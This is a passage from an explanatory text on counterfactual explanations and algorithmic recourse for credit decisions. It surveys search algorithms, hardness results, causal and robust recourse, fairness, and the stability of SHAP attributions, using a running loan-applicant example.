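The diversity of a set of counterfactuals is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair is 1/(1 + distance). For two counterfactuals, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + distance)². A counterfactual with savings of 7.5 and one with an income of 52 are 2.7 apart, so their diversity is 0.93. Two counterfactuals with savings of 7.5 and 7.6 have a diversity of only 0.03.

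These aims conflict. DiCE's sets of answers were more varied than those from searches without the diversity term, but the answers were further from the original case. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that diversity also reduces realism, especially when features depend strongly on one another. If people with high incomes nearly always have large savings, there are few realistic ways to change one without the other.

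### What the algorithms need and what they guarantee

| Type of search | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, for one answer or a diverse set | The slope of the model's output for each feature | Nothing; it may stop early or fail |
| Solver | The complete model, written as a formula | An answer if one exists, and a proven minimum distance |
| Genetic search | Queries | Nothing about distance |
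| Paths through real data | Queries and real people's records | Only real records as answers, but possibly none |
| Generative model | Training data, and the black box's outputs during training | Nothing about distance |
| Language-model agent | Queries, limits on each feature, and a language model | Approval of every answer it returns, but nothing about distance |

Gradient search calculates which small change to each feature would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. Wachter and colleagues use this method, as does the original version of DiCE. It suits neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly, but not decision trees, whose outputs stay flat and then jump. It also doesn't suit an outsider who sees only "approve" or "refuse". A later version of DiCE avoids these problems by trying random changes, which requires only querying the model.

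DiCE's success rate depends heavily on the data. In the original tests, nearly all of its answers changed the model's decision, even when it had to produce ten at a time. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports success rates of 96–100% on three datasets but as low as 68% on hospital triage records. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), only a third of DiCE's answers changed the decision. The answers were still very close to the original cases on average, because the failed ones had barely changed anything. Average distance is therefore meaningful only for answers that succeed. The bank can check each answer with a single query, but if they all fail, it has no explanation to send.

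A solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists. Karimi and colleagues' method, MACE, translates the model and the distance into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any approved application lies within a given distance. Each check halves the range that could contain the smallest distance. Suppose the range for Ana starts as 0 to 3. The solver finds an approved application within 1.5 and another within 0.75, proves that none exists within 0.375, finds one within 0.563 and proves that none exists within 0.469. After these five checks, the smallest distance must lie between 0.469 and 0.563, and more checks would narrow it down to 0.5.

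In tests on 500 rejected cases per model, MACE always found a counterfactual. Its answers were on average 70% closer than those of competing methods on census data, 75% closer on credit data and 21% closer on reoffending data. Despite the paper's title, the method is not model-agnostic. The solver needs the whole model, so the bank could use it but Ana could not. The neural networks in the tests had only two layers of ten units, and Karimi and colleagues leave larger models for future work. *NICE* (2021) left MACE out of its comparison, partly because the solver made MACE slow.

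Genetic search needs far less access to the model. It starts with altered versions of the application, keeps those that come closest to reversing the decision while staying near the original, and randomly combines and changes them to produce the next generation. It can handle categories and sudden jumps because it doesn't calculate a slope. *NICE* describes one genetic method, GeCo, as comparatively fast and tending to change few features. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, call evolutionary search the most popular choice for data with categories, but note that it cannot guarantee finding the closest counterfactual.

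FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, finds both a record that the model would approve and a route to it. It links records of real people who resemble one another, and treats a link as longer if it crosses a region with little data. It then finds the shortest route from Ana's record to the record of someone the model approves with enough confidence. An analyst can delete links that make no sense, such as one from an older person to a younger one.

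With strict settings, FACE may find no route, and Poyiadzi and colleagues loosened their settings until it found one. They tested the method on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of real images. Neither test shows that the steps would suit a borrower. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a widely used version needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, so the analyst has to work with a sample. Each answer FACE gives is also another customer's file, which a bank using the method would have to avoid revealing.

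Generative models learn from data to produce new, realistic records. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) train a network that compresses a person's record into a few numbers and rebuilds it as a counterfactual. Training penalizes counterfactuals that fail to change the decision, alter many features, lie in regions with little data or break rules such as "someone who gains a degree must also get older". These penalties make such counterfactuals less likely but do not exclude them, whereas a solver requires every answer to meet the same rules.

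Once trained, a generator is fast. *PAR* (2026) reports that its generator took much less time per answer than methods that run a new search for each person, although some of those methods succeeded slightly more often. But the bank must first collect data and train the generator, and it may have to repeat the training when it replaces its model.

### Language-model agents

The newest methods use a large language model to suggest the changes. In Tabei (2026), *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, the search begins with the refused application. At each step, the language model, GLM-5.3, receives one version of the application and a record of recent attempts and their results. It then proposes five edits, each changing up to three features. The program rejects edits that break the rules, tests the others on the decision model, and uses the results to pick a promising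 version to edit next. The search is limited to 30 language model calls per person.

Tabei compared this method with the random version of DiCE on 400 cases from four datasets, three of them about credit. Two answers counted as distinct only if they differed in a category or noticeably in a number.

| Average per case | Language-model agent | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct counterfactuals | 75.2 | 21.0 |
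| Features changed per counterfactual | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Queries to the decision model | 127 | 10,000 |
| Search time in seconds | 232 | 1 |

Both methods found at least one counterfactual for nearly everyone, the agent for 395 cases and DiCE for 398. The two budgets are not equivalent, since only the agent uses a language model, and Tabei ran the agent only once per case. Still, DiCE returned nothing when Tabei limited it to 1,000 queries, so an auditor would do better with the agent if the bank allowed only a few hundred. An applicant, however, has little use for 75 counterfactuals that each change four features. When Tabei allowed only one change per edit, the agent found 52.5 counterfactuals per case and changed 2.8 features on average, which was still more features than DiCE changed.

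In the same test, Growing Spheres, which samples at increasing distances from the original case, found answers for only 12 of the 400 cases, and C-CHVAE, a generative method, found them for only four. Tabei had to adapt both methods to mixed data and to rules about permitted changes, so these results are weak evidence of how they perform in the settings they were designed for.

Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CEL* that published comparisons use different models, data splits, rules and definitions of the same measure, so a method's rank can reflect the set-up more than the method. Their benchmark runs 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions. It measures whether the suggested changes reverse the decision, how far they move from the original case, how many features they alter and how well the results fit the data. No single score combines these measures, so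 a bank still has to decide which matters most to its applicants.

### Limits on any algorithm

For many models, there is probably no algorithm that can find the closest counterfactual quickly in every case. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how the difficulty grows with the size of the model. Finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard for neural networks of a common type and for ensembles of decision trees, as is computing exact Shapley values. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would imply that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think this is false, but nobody has proved it either way.

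Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a change whose loss, as defined by Wachter and colleagues, is within a fixed factor of the minimum. The result holds even if the factor is allowed to grow exponentially with the size of the model. It covers neural networks with a single hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models.

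The proofs apply to yes/no features and to the hardest cases, which may never arise with real applicants. Little is known about continuous features such as income. Still, unless a bank has used a solver or a model that is easy to search, it cannot promise that it has found the closest change, and a failed search does not prove that no counterfactual exists.

A bank can find a closest counterfactual efficiently if it uses only single decision trees or models that are monotonic, meaning that moving a feature in the favourable direction never makes the outcome worse. The loan model is monotonic, because higher income, higher savings or a clean payment record never lowers the score. Listing all the closest counterfactuals can still be hard for such models. Extra requirements can also make it hard to find even one. For example, if a neural network has to judge whether each counterfactual is realistic,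 the search becomes hard even for a model that just adds up weighted features and applies a threshold.

Faster computers would not remove a second kind of limit. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine properties that someone might want from a method and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. One of these combinations consists of three reasonable demands:

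- Success: every case gets at least one explanation.
- Novelty: the explanation contains only values that differ from the person's current ones.
- Strong validity: anyone with the values in the explanation gets a different decision, whatever their other features.

A model might approve only applicants who tick exactly one of two boxes, so someone who ticks neither is refused. Telling this person to "tick the first box" does not guarantee approval, because anyone who ticks both is refused too. The explanation would have to add "and leave the second box empty", but that box is already empty, so this is not a new value. A method that requires both novelty and strong validity therefore cannot give this person an explanation.

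Most methods give up strong validity. Savings of 7.5 would get Ana a loan, but someone with the same savings and an income of 10 would score at most 25. To guarantee approval for everyone, savings alone would have to reach 22.5, or income alone 60, and both figures are far higher than Ana needs. It is also impossible to combine always providing an explanation, giving the same one to everyone with the same decision, and mentioning only values that are new to each of them.

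Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual according to the properties they satisfy. Nearly all existing methods produce only the type that lists new values that would reverse the decision in one person's case. Other types identify which of a person's current values the decision depends on, or what separates everyone with one outcome from everyone else. A regulator who wants to know how a model treats refused applicants in general would need a type that describes a whole class of decisions.

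### Assumptions hidden in the explanation

Even a correct and provably closest counterfactual may not help the person who receives it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that such explanations rely on, and applies the same criticism to the lists of principal reasons that American lenders send.

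The first assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Earn more" can mean working longer hours, waiting for a raise or changing jobs. A new job would also reset the length of employment, which many lenders consider.

The second is that the spread of the data shows how to compare changes in different features. Suppose another lender uses the same formula as Ana's bank, but its applicants' incomes vary twice as much, so it divides changes in income by 20 instead of 10. The counterfactual with savings of 7.5 is still at a distance of 0.5, but the one with savings of 5 and an income of 35 is now the closest, at 0.39 instead of 0.64. The two lenders would give Ana different explanations for the same score because of other people's incomes. Neither scale reflects how hard it is for her to save or earn another thousand euros. Barocas and colleagues would prefer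 to measure changes by the money, effort or time they require, but these also differ from person to person.

They add that the easiest change may be the wrong one to report. If a decision depended largely on race, a search for easy changes would leave out race, and the applicant might believe that the outcome had been under their control.

The third assumption is that the decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life. A recommendation to stay longer in the same job is bad advice for somebody who needs the health insurance that a new employer offers. People may also change things that the explanation does not mention. If Ana saves 7.5 thousand euros but meanwhile takes a pay cut from 30 to 29, she will score 39. The bank's statement was true only if everything else stayed the same, and she had no way of knowing that her income mattered.

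The last assumption is that the model will stay the same while the person acts on the explanation, and that steady progress towards the stated value will improve their score. Barocas and colleagues describe a possible model that gives people with two to four years in their job a higher score than those with five or more, so an applicant could overshoot. Ana doesn't face this risk because the loan model is monotonic.

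The outcome also has to be yes or no, but lenders set interest rates too. If Ana's bank offered a lower rate for scores of 50 or more, she would need savings of 12.5 to get it. A letter that mentioned only savings of 7.5 would lead her to the more expensive loan, and she might not find out that a cheaper one existed.

The bank would have to know about Ana's health, family and plans to choose the most useful counterfactual for her, and it should not collect that information. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because an explanation meant to give people more control would require them to give up privacy. A varied set of counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes herself, would let Ana use what she knows about her own life without sharing it. But each additional answer reveals more of the model, so a bank that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to offer few.

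## Turning a counterfactual into advice a person can follow

The bank's model would approve Ana with savings of 7,500 euros, so that counterfactual is correct, but it can still be bad advice. She may be unable to save that much. The search changed each feature separately, so it may have missed an easier combination of changes. The bank may also change its model before she reapplies, perhaps because other applicants followed the same advice.

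### What a person can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, count as recourse only changes to inputs that a person can act on. Nobody can change their age. People can gain a PhD but not lose one. They can also marry or divorce, but a lender should not ask them to. The search therefore allows only some actions:

advice = the cheapest action a in A(x) for which the model approves x + a

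Here x is the person's application and A(x) is the set of actions open to that person. For models that add up weighted features, a solver takes less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action that would get the application approved, or to prove to the bank that no action in A(x) would.

Ana can't undo her missed payment, but the model counts only payments missed in the last year. If she pays on time from now on, the penalty will disappear within a year and she will score 38. Saving one thousand more would then be enough, which may suit her better than saving 3.5 thousand now. Waiting would not help if the model penalized her for ever having missed a payment.

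Ustun and colleagues found a feature of that kind in models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. It recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, and it left some people with no recourse. They suggest counting only recent defaults. They also found that routine training settings that made the model use fewer features hardly affected its accuracy but nearly doubled the median cost of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39. A cost of 0.39 means that a person has to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles, for example from the 30th to the 69th.

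### Reasons that lead nowhere

American lenders often choose the reasons in their refusal letters by taking the features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often such a list gives the applicant anything useful to do. Their score for a feature is

responsiveness = share of the possible changes to that feature alone after which the model approves

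Suppose the bank considers increases in whole thousands of euros, up to 20 for Ana's savings and up to 60 for her income.

| Feature | Changes considered | Changes that lead to approval | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5 to 20 | 8 to 20 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| Income | 31 to 60 | 52 to 60 | 9/30 = 0.30 |
| Missed payment | removal | none | 0 |

Income therefore ranks above the missed payment, the reverse of their order in the SHAP comparison with Bo. The responsiveness score also has a weakness, because it depends on the range of values considered. If the bank assumed that Ana could earn at most 50, the score for income would be zero.

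Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the top four features for each person the models refused. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple additive model.

| Dataset | Refused applicants whom no single change would help | LIME lists without a responsive feature | SHAP lists without a responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 59.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% |
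| German credit | 25.8% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% |

Not all of these failures are due to LIME and SHAP. In the HELOC data, 22.2% of the refused applicants could not get approval by any permitted change, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together. Every possible list fails both groups by this measure, although a list that named the right pair might still help some people in the second group. Among the 41.0% who could succeed by changing one feature, SHAP listed a useful feature for just over half and LIME for fewer than one in five. Removing features that nobody can change before making the list lowered SHAP's failure rate only from 77.3% to 70.3%.

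Even a letter that names a responsive feature can mislead if it doesn't say how far to change the feature and in which direction. One applicant who was using 99% of their available credit would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have been approved only by earning at least 581 less.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing only responsive features, and telling developers or regulators about people who can do nothing to change their refusal. Ana's list would include savings and income but not the missed payment, which lowered her score by 20 points. A lender that has to state its principal reasons would still need to mention the missed payment, so the letter should keep the reasons for the refusal separate from the advice.

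### Acting on one feature moves others

The searches in the previous section treat the features of an application as independent, but someone who earns more usually saves more too. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore argue that advice should describe an intervention, meaning an action whose effects on other features also count. To work out those effects, the analyst needs a structural causal model, a set of equations relating each feature to its causes and to unobserved factors.

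Suppose that each extra thousand of income adds 0.5 thousand to savings:

savings = 0.5 × income + u

The term u stands for everything else that affects a person's savings, such as rent or children. The calculation for Ana has three steps:

1. Work out u from her present data. With an income of 30 and savings of 4, u is 4 − 15 = −11.
2. Set her income to a new value, here 33.5.
3. Recalculate what depends on it. Her savings become 16.75 − 11 = 5.75.

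Her penalty falls to 5, and her score is 33.5 + 11.5 − 5 = 40. An income rise of 3.5 is enough, whereas the plain counterfactual required a rise of 22.

Measured as in the previous section, the rise in income is a change of 3.5/10 = 0.35, smaller than the 0.50 change needed if Ana raises her savings directly. But her new application, with both features changed, is 0.60 away from her old one. A search for the closest approved application would therefore miss the action that requires the smallest change. The equation also leaves out time, since a higher income takes months or years to add to savings.

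In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a loan applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The plain counterfactual is a salary of $100,000. But because the applicant saves 30% of their salary, a raise also increases their savings, and $85,000 is enough. The researchers also fitted causal equations to German credit data and compared plain counterfactual advice with causal advice for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. Following the plain counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the plain counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Under the causal method, he could wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan.

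Side effects can also hurt the person following the advice. If a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill to match a counterfactual with a higher altitude, the lower temperature there might cancel the benefit.

The causal view also distinguishes whether a feature can change from whether a person can change it directly, which the independent view treats as the same question. People cannot set their own credit scores, but a score can rise when they pay off a debt. A search that holds such features fixed would miss that route.

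### If the causal model is wrong

The advice to earn 3.5 thousand more depends on the figure of 0.5 being accurate. The table shows what happens if Ana follows the advice and the true figure is lower.

| Savings added per extra thousand of income | Savings after the rise | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 40 | approval |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 39.3 | refusal |
| 0.25 | 4.875 | 23.25 | refusal |
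| 0 | 4 | 21.5 | refusal |

Raising her savings directly to 7.5 would work in every row, as long as her income stays at 30. It takes more effort than the income rise but doesn't depend on the disputed figure.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong causal model can lead to actions that are too burdensome or don't work. One of its remedies is to estimate how an action affects people similar to the applicant, which requires less knowledge than predicting its effect on one individual.

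The direction of cause and effect can be uncertain too. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) describe a mortgage applicant whose data fit two explanations: savings reduce debt, or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails if the other is true. A slightly harder action, which changes both savings and debt, works under both.

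Such an action doesn't always exist. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, Li and colleagues found an action for 341 people that their fitted models predicted would lead to a loan under every candidate causal structure. It worked for 251 of them (74%). When they required success under only some of the structures, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184 (42%). The stricter rule still failed for about a quarter of the people it advised because the equations were also estimates.

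### When the model changes

Recourse takes time, and lenders change their standards. If the bank raises its pass mark from 40 to 42 while Ana is saving, her 7.5 thousand will bring her only 40 points, and she will need 8.5 thousand to pass. Ana's own circumstances may change too. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) object that most methods model a different past in which a person's hidden circumstances stay fixed, while real recourse involves a second decision, made after those circumstances may have changed. They propose estimating the effect of recourse from records of the same people before and after they acted, where such records exist.

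A bank can also replace its model with one that is just as accurate overall. Equally accurate models can decide the same case differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose a second loan model quadruples the penalty when savings are below 8, instead of below 5 as in the first model. Both models make the same decisions about Ana, Bo, Cem and Dee, so those four cases are no reason to prefer either. But if Ana comes back with savings of 7.5, she gets 40 points from the first model and 25 from the second. Savings of 8 would be enough under both models.

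Robust recourse means advice that works under a whole range of models, and the extra 0.5 thousand is its price. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, consider all models whose error on the training data is within a small tolerance ε of the best one. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the best model's weights θ, which gives a formula for the lowest score that any model in it would assign to an application x:

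lowest score = θ·x − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

H measures how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from θ. Where the data leave the weights uncertain, the error grows slowly and the formula subtracts more. The method then looks for the closest application whose lowest score still passes. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for models that add up weighted features, a larger tolerance always produces a more distant counterfactual.

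The researchers tested ElliCE with neural networks on credit data from the scoring company FICO. When they retrained the network from new random starting points, 83% of the answers from an earlier method, T:Rex, remained valid. None remained valid under every model in a set of similarly accurate ones that the researchers made by deliberately altering the weights. All of ElliCE's answers passed both tests, but in the second, harder test they were farther from the original applications, at an average distance of 5.06 compared with 2.77 for T:Rex. Robust advice can still be impossible to follow. One robust counterfactual for a German applicant changed the person's age until the researchers prohibited changes to age.

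Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured the trade-off differently, by fixing how far a person could move and counting successes. The test used 24 additive models of German credit data and applicants whom at least half of the models refused.

| Requirement, with a maximum distance of 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| An action that satisfies one model, averaged over the models | 92.5% |
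| An action for each of the 24 models, possibly a different one each time | 64.4% |
| A single action that satisfies all 24 models | 57.2% |

With a maximum distance of 5, Jabbari's method found a single action for 99.7% of the applicants. Most of them could therefore get robust advice if they were able to make a much larger change.

Jabbari's method protects people only against the models on its list. On the Give Me Some Credit data, all of its answers satisfied the 24 listed models, but none satisfied all of 50 other models of similar accuracy. 99% of ElliCE's answers satisfied all 50. But on four of the six datasets, Jabbari's method did at least as well as ElliCE on unlisted models.

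Both methods place the burden of the uncertainty on the applicant, although the bank decides when to change its model. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as a year. Ana would then need 7.5 thousand, and the bank would bear the risk of a few loans that its newer model would have refused. The promise would also have to cover any conditions the bank did not tell her about. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must stay the same, or adding a margin in case they change.

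### Gaming and real improvement

Suppose a friend lends Ana 3.5 thousand euros for the day she applies. Her recorded savings rise to 7.5 thousand and the model approves her application, but she is no more likely to repay. Researchers call this gaming, as opposed to improvement, which makes the good outcome itself more likely.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that advice should aim at improvement. The difference from causal recourse lies in the condition that an action has to meet:

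causal recourse: the cheapest action a for which P(the model approves, given x and a) ≥ t

improvement-focused recourse: the cheapest action a for which P(the person would repay, given x and a) ≥ t

Here t is the required probability of success. If the model predicts repayment accurately, an action that makes someone creditworthy will usually get them approved too.

Gaming also harms later applicants. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that successful candidates often have a master's degree in software engineering or are very active on GitHub, a code-sharing website. A degree teaches people to program, but GitHub activity is only a result of skill, and software can fake it with automatic daily entries. If the company advises rejected applicants to be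 more active and many of them use such software, activity will stop indicating skill. The next version of the model will no longer use it, and people who followed the advice will be rejected again.

The same could happen at the bank. If many applicants borrow money for a day to raise their savings, the bank may find that savings predict repayment less well and halve the weight it gives to savings. Ana's 7.5 thousand in savings would then count for 7.5 points instead of 15, and she would score 32.5.

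Advice is performatively valid if it still works after the decision maker retrains the model on data that include people who followed it. König and colleagues prove that this holds when, given a person's new data, knowing that they acted on advice doesn't help predict the outcome. The condition fails at the bank if people who followed its advice to reach 7.5 thousand repay less often than people who already had that much. In their experiments, plain counterfactuals and causal recourse often became invalid because they recommended changing effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. Improvement-focused advice stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

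Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, reach a compatible result for credit data. Their causal model includes each action's effect on the true outcome, and they find that training a lender's model to account for applicants' responses reduces the incentive to game it.

Improvement-focused advice requires even more causal knowledge than causal recourse does, because the analyst has to know what makes people repay. This is hard to work out. Savings, for example, are partly a cause of repayment because they help a borrower through a bad month, but they are also a sign of careful budgeting, which a sudden deposit does not create.

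The word "gaming" also reflects the decision maker's point of view. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) notes that the label often expresses a moral judgement, and cites an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a decision rule. For instance, someone who gets a lower score from a model because they misused capital letters on a form has good reason to fix only the capitals.

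### Unequal costs

The same decision can be much harder for one person to reverse than for another. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on people of all ages and another on data without anyone under 35, as can happen when young people have too little credit history. They set both models to approve the same share of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse, a measure of how hard a decision is to reverse, was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. In German credit data, this measure also differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the model did not use gender.

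*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) credits Gupta and colleagues with the first study of fairness in recourse itself, and examines the question using causal models. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) distinguish individual fairness, which requires similar advice for similar people, from group fairness. Group fairness can be tested by equal effectiveness, which means that advice works for the same share of each group, or by equal choice, which means that each group has a similar number of workable options. Because these group aims can conflict with individual fairness, the researchers train a system to balance the two.

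Jabbari found that robust advice, which asks for one action that satisfies all the models, generally widened the gap in success rates between groups. Allowing people to move further did not reliably narrow it. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the gap between people under 40 and older people fell from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points when the maximum distance doubled, but on data about reoffending, the gap between women and men rose from 7.0 to 16.5 points. The estimates are uncertain, but they give a bank reason to check each group separately.

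Most of these measures compare distances in the data, which can hide differences in effort. If Ana can save 100 euros a month, she needs 35 months to save 3,500 euros, while someone who can save 500 a month needs seven. A bank that gives both the same advice treats them equally by every measure based on distance. Fairer advice also can't make up for an unfair model. If one group has to change more to be approved, the bank can equalise the advice only by hiding easier options from the other group, so it has to change the model itself, as with the feature that permanently recorded a past default.

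### Agency or steering

Philosophers disagree about whether such advice gives people control or takes it away. Huang and Grote describe two defences of recourse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if they understand how institutions will respond to them and can correct bad outcomes. On this view, Ana benefits from knowing what would get her the loan even if she decides not to pursue it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien start from the capability approach, which judges a person's situation by the real options they have. For them, recourse has value only if the advice is feasible and varied enough to suit different lives, so a single instruction to earn 52 thousand would not be enough.

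The opposing worry is that a bank can use advice to steer people, rewarding some financial or educational choices and ignoring others. Huang and Grote cite Sullivan and Kasirzadeh for the concern that this may be paternalistic. Improvement-focused recourse strengthens this concern because it deliberately withholds routes to approval that the bank considers gaming. The bank can reply that a loan Ana can't repay would harm her too, but that argument is stronger for advice about debt than for advice about whom to live with or what to study.

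Offering several options reduces the steering, but each still requires the applicant to adapt to the model. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that such advice is misleading when the decision itself was wrong. If the bank has no good reason to quadruple the penalty for people with little money, telling Ana to save more makes her work around the bank's mistake. Ustun and colleagues favour recourse in lending and hiring because people should be able to influence decisions about their own lives. That argument supports giving Ana both the advice and a way to challenge the penalty.

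## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

Before the bank sends Ana an attribution or tells her how much to save, it should check that the explanation is faithful and stable. An explanation is unstable if it changes when nothing relevant has. The check that takes the least work is to run the explanation method again. The tester can then change the input slightly, compare the explanation with another method's, and finally use the explanation to predict new outputs and query the model to check the predictions. Testers should keep to this order because someone who skips the repeat run can mistake random variation for an effect of the changed input or the other method.

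### Repeating the run

Kernel SHAP usually compares an applicant with a random sample of other people, so two runs on the same application can give different attributions. Suppose the bank's software draws two of the other three applicants as Ana's reference group.

| Reference group | Income | Savings | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and Cem | −15 | −7.75 | −16.25 |
| Bo and Dee | −7.5 | −21.25 | −6.25 |
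| Cem and Dee | −12.5 | −9.5 | −10 |

The top-ranked feature differs from group to group, although every row is correct for its own group. Results vary less with larger groups, but Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that the problem persists with groups of 100, a size that SHAP's own tutorials often use. They use "explanation multiplicity" to mean that one method gives several valid but different explanations of the same case.

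They used four datasets, two of them about credit, and five types of model. For each person, they kept the trained model fixed, ran SHAP five times with new reference groups, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They measured the distance between the two lists of shares, and also how far the top three features differed:

top-3 distance = 1 − (number of features in both lists) / (number of features in either list)

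If two runs share two of their top three features, the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The researchers judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with distances between randomly varied attributions or rankings.

The explanations looked stable when measured by the distance between shares, since almost no pair exceeded the random benchmark. The rankings were much less stable. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, the top three features differed in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The highest figure came from the Give Me Some Credit data, where even the most important feature differed across the five runs for 67.7% of people, compared with 8.1% on the German credit data. Rankings can change when shares barely move because several features often have nearly equal shares. A lender that lists the top reasons in a letter should therefore test whether the ranking is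 stable.

The model gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The five runs ranked the applicant's features as follows.

| Feature | Range of ranks | Runs with the feature in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

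No feature ranked in the top three in four or more runs. This applicant is an extreme case, since three features met that standard for the typical person in the same data. But the case shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation.

More computation reduces the disagreement. On the Give Me Some Credit data, increasing the reference group from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of comparisons with different top three features from 49% to 19%. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, using all the training data as the reference group almost eliminated the disagreement. On the German data, which has 16 features, Kernel SHAP still has to sample combinations of features, and 9–13% of comparisons for neural networks continued to differ.

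A bank can also make its runs agree by replacing the random group with a fixed summary of the data, but this changes what the attribution measures. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, fixed summaries gave different top three features from the full reference group in 89% of comparisons, while random groups did so in 6%. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that they are close to the intended answer.

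Running SHAP five times for one refusal letter would take less than a minute, since one run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results instead of a single run. They also retrained the models. On the smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did.

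### Moving the input slightly

Two applicants with almost the same data should normally receive almost the same reasons. *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, a textbook chapter on credit scoring, gives a measure that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018:

instability at x = largest value of ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ for inputs x′ close to x

Here A(x) is the list of shares for the input x, and the bars stand for distance. The tester tries random inputs close to the original and keeps the largest ratio. The chapter recommends a value below 5 once all features are on a common scale, but it doesn't derive this limit.

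A high ratio does not always mean the explanation is faulty. With Bo as the reference, raising Ana's savings from 4.99 to 5.01 changes the share of her missed payment from −12.5 to −5 and the share of her savings from −17.52 to −9.98. The ratio is above 500, but the attribution should jump here because her score also jumps by 15 points. The tester should worry when the explanation changes a lot but the score hardly changes.

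*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found such cases after a different small change, grouping numerical values into ranges. With three ranges per feature, SHAP's shares typically moved by about 5% of their total in one of the tests, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more ranges, LIME's shares moved no more than they did from simply running LIME again, so comparing one run before the change with one run after it could not have distinguished the effect from noise. The top of the ranking never moved in these tests, so someone reading only the top three features would not have noticed a change.

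### Comparing methods

A bank whose explanation passes both checks may still get a different one from another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. They used the interviewees' descriptions to define six measures of how closely two explanations agree. Four count the top features that appear in both explanations, those that also have the same rank, those that also have the same sign, and those that match in both rank and sign. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

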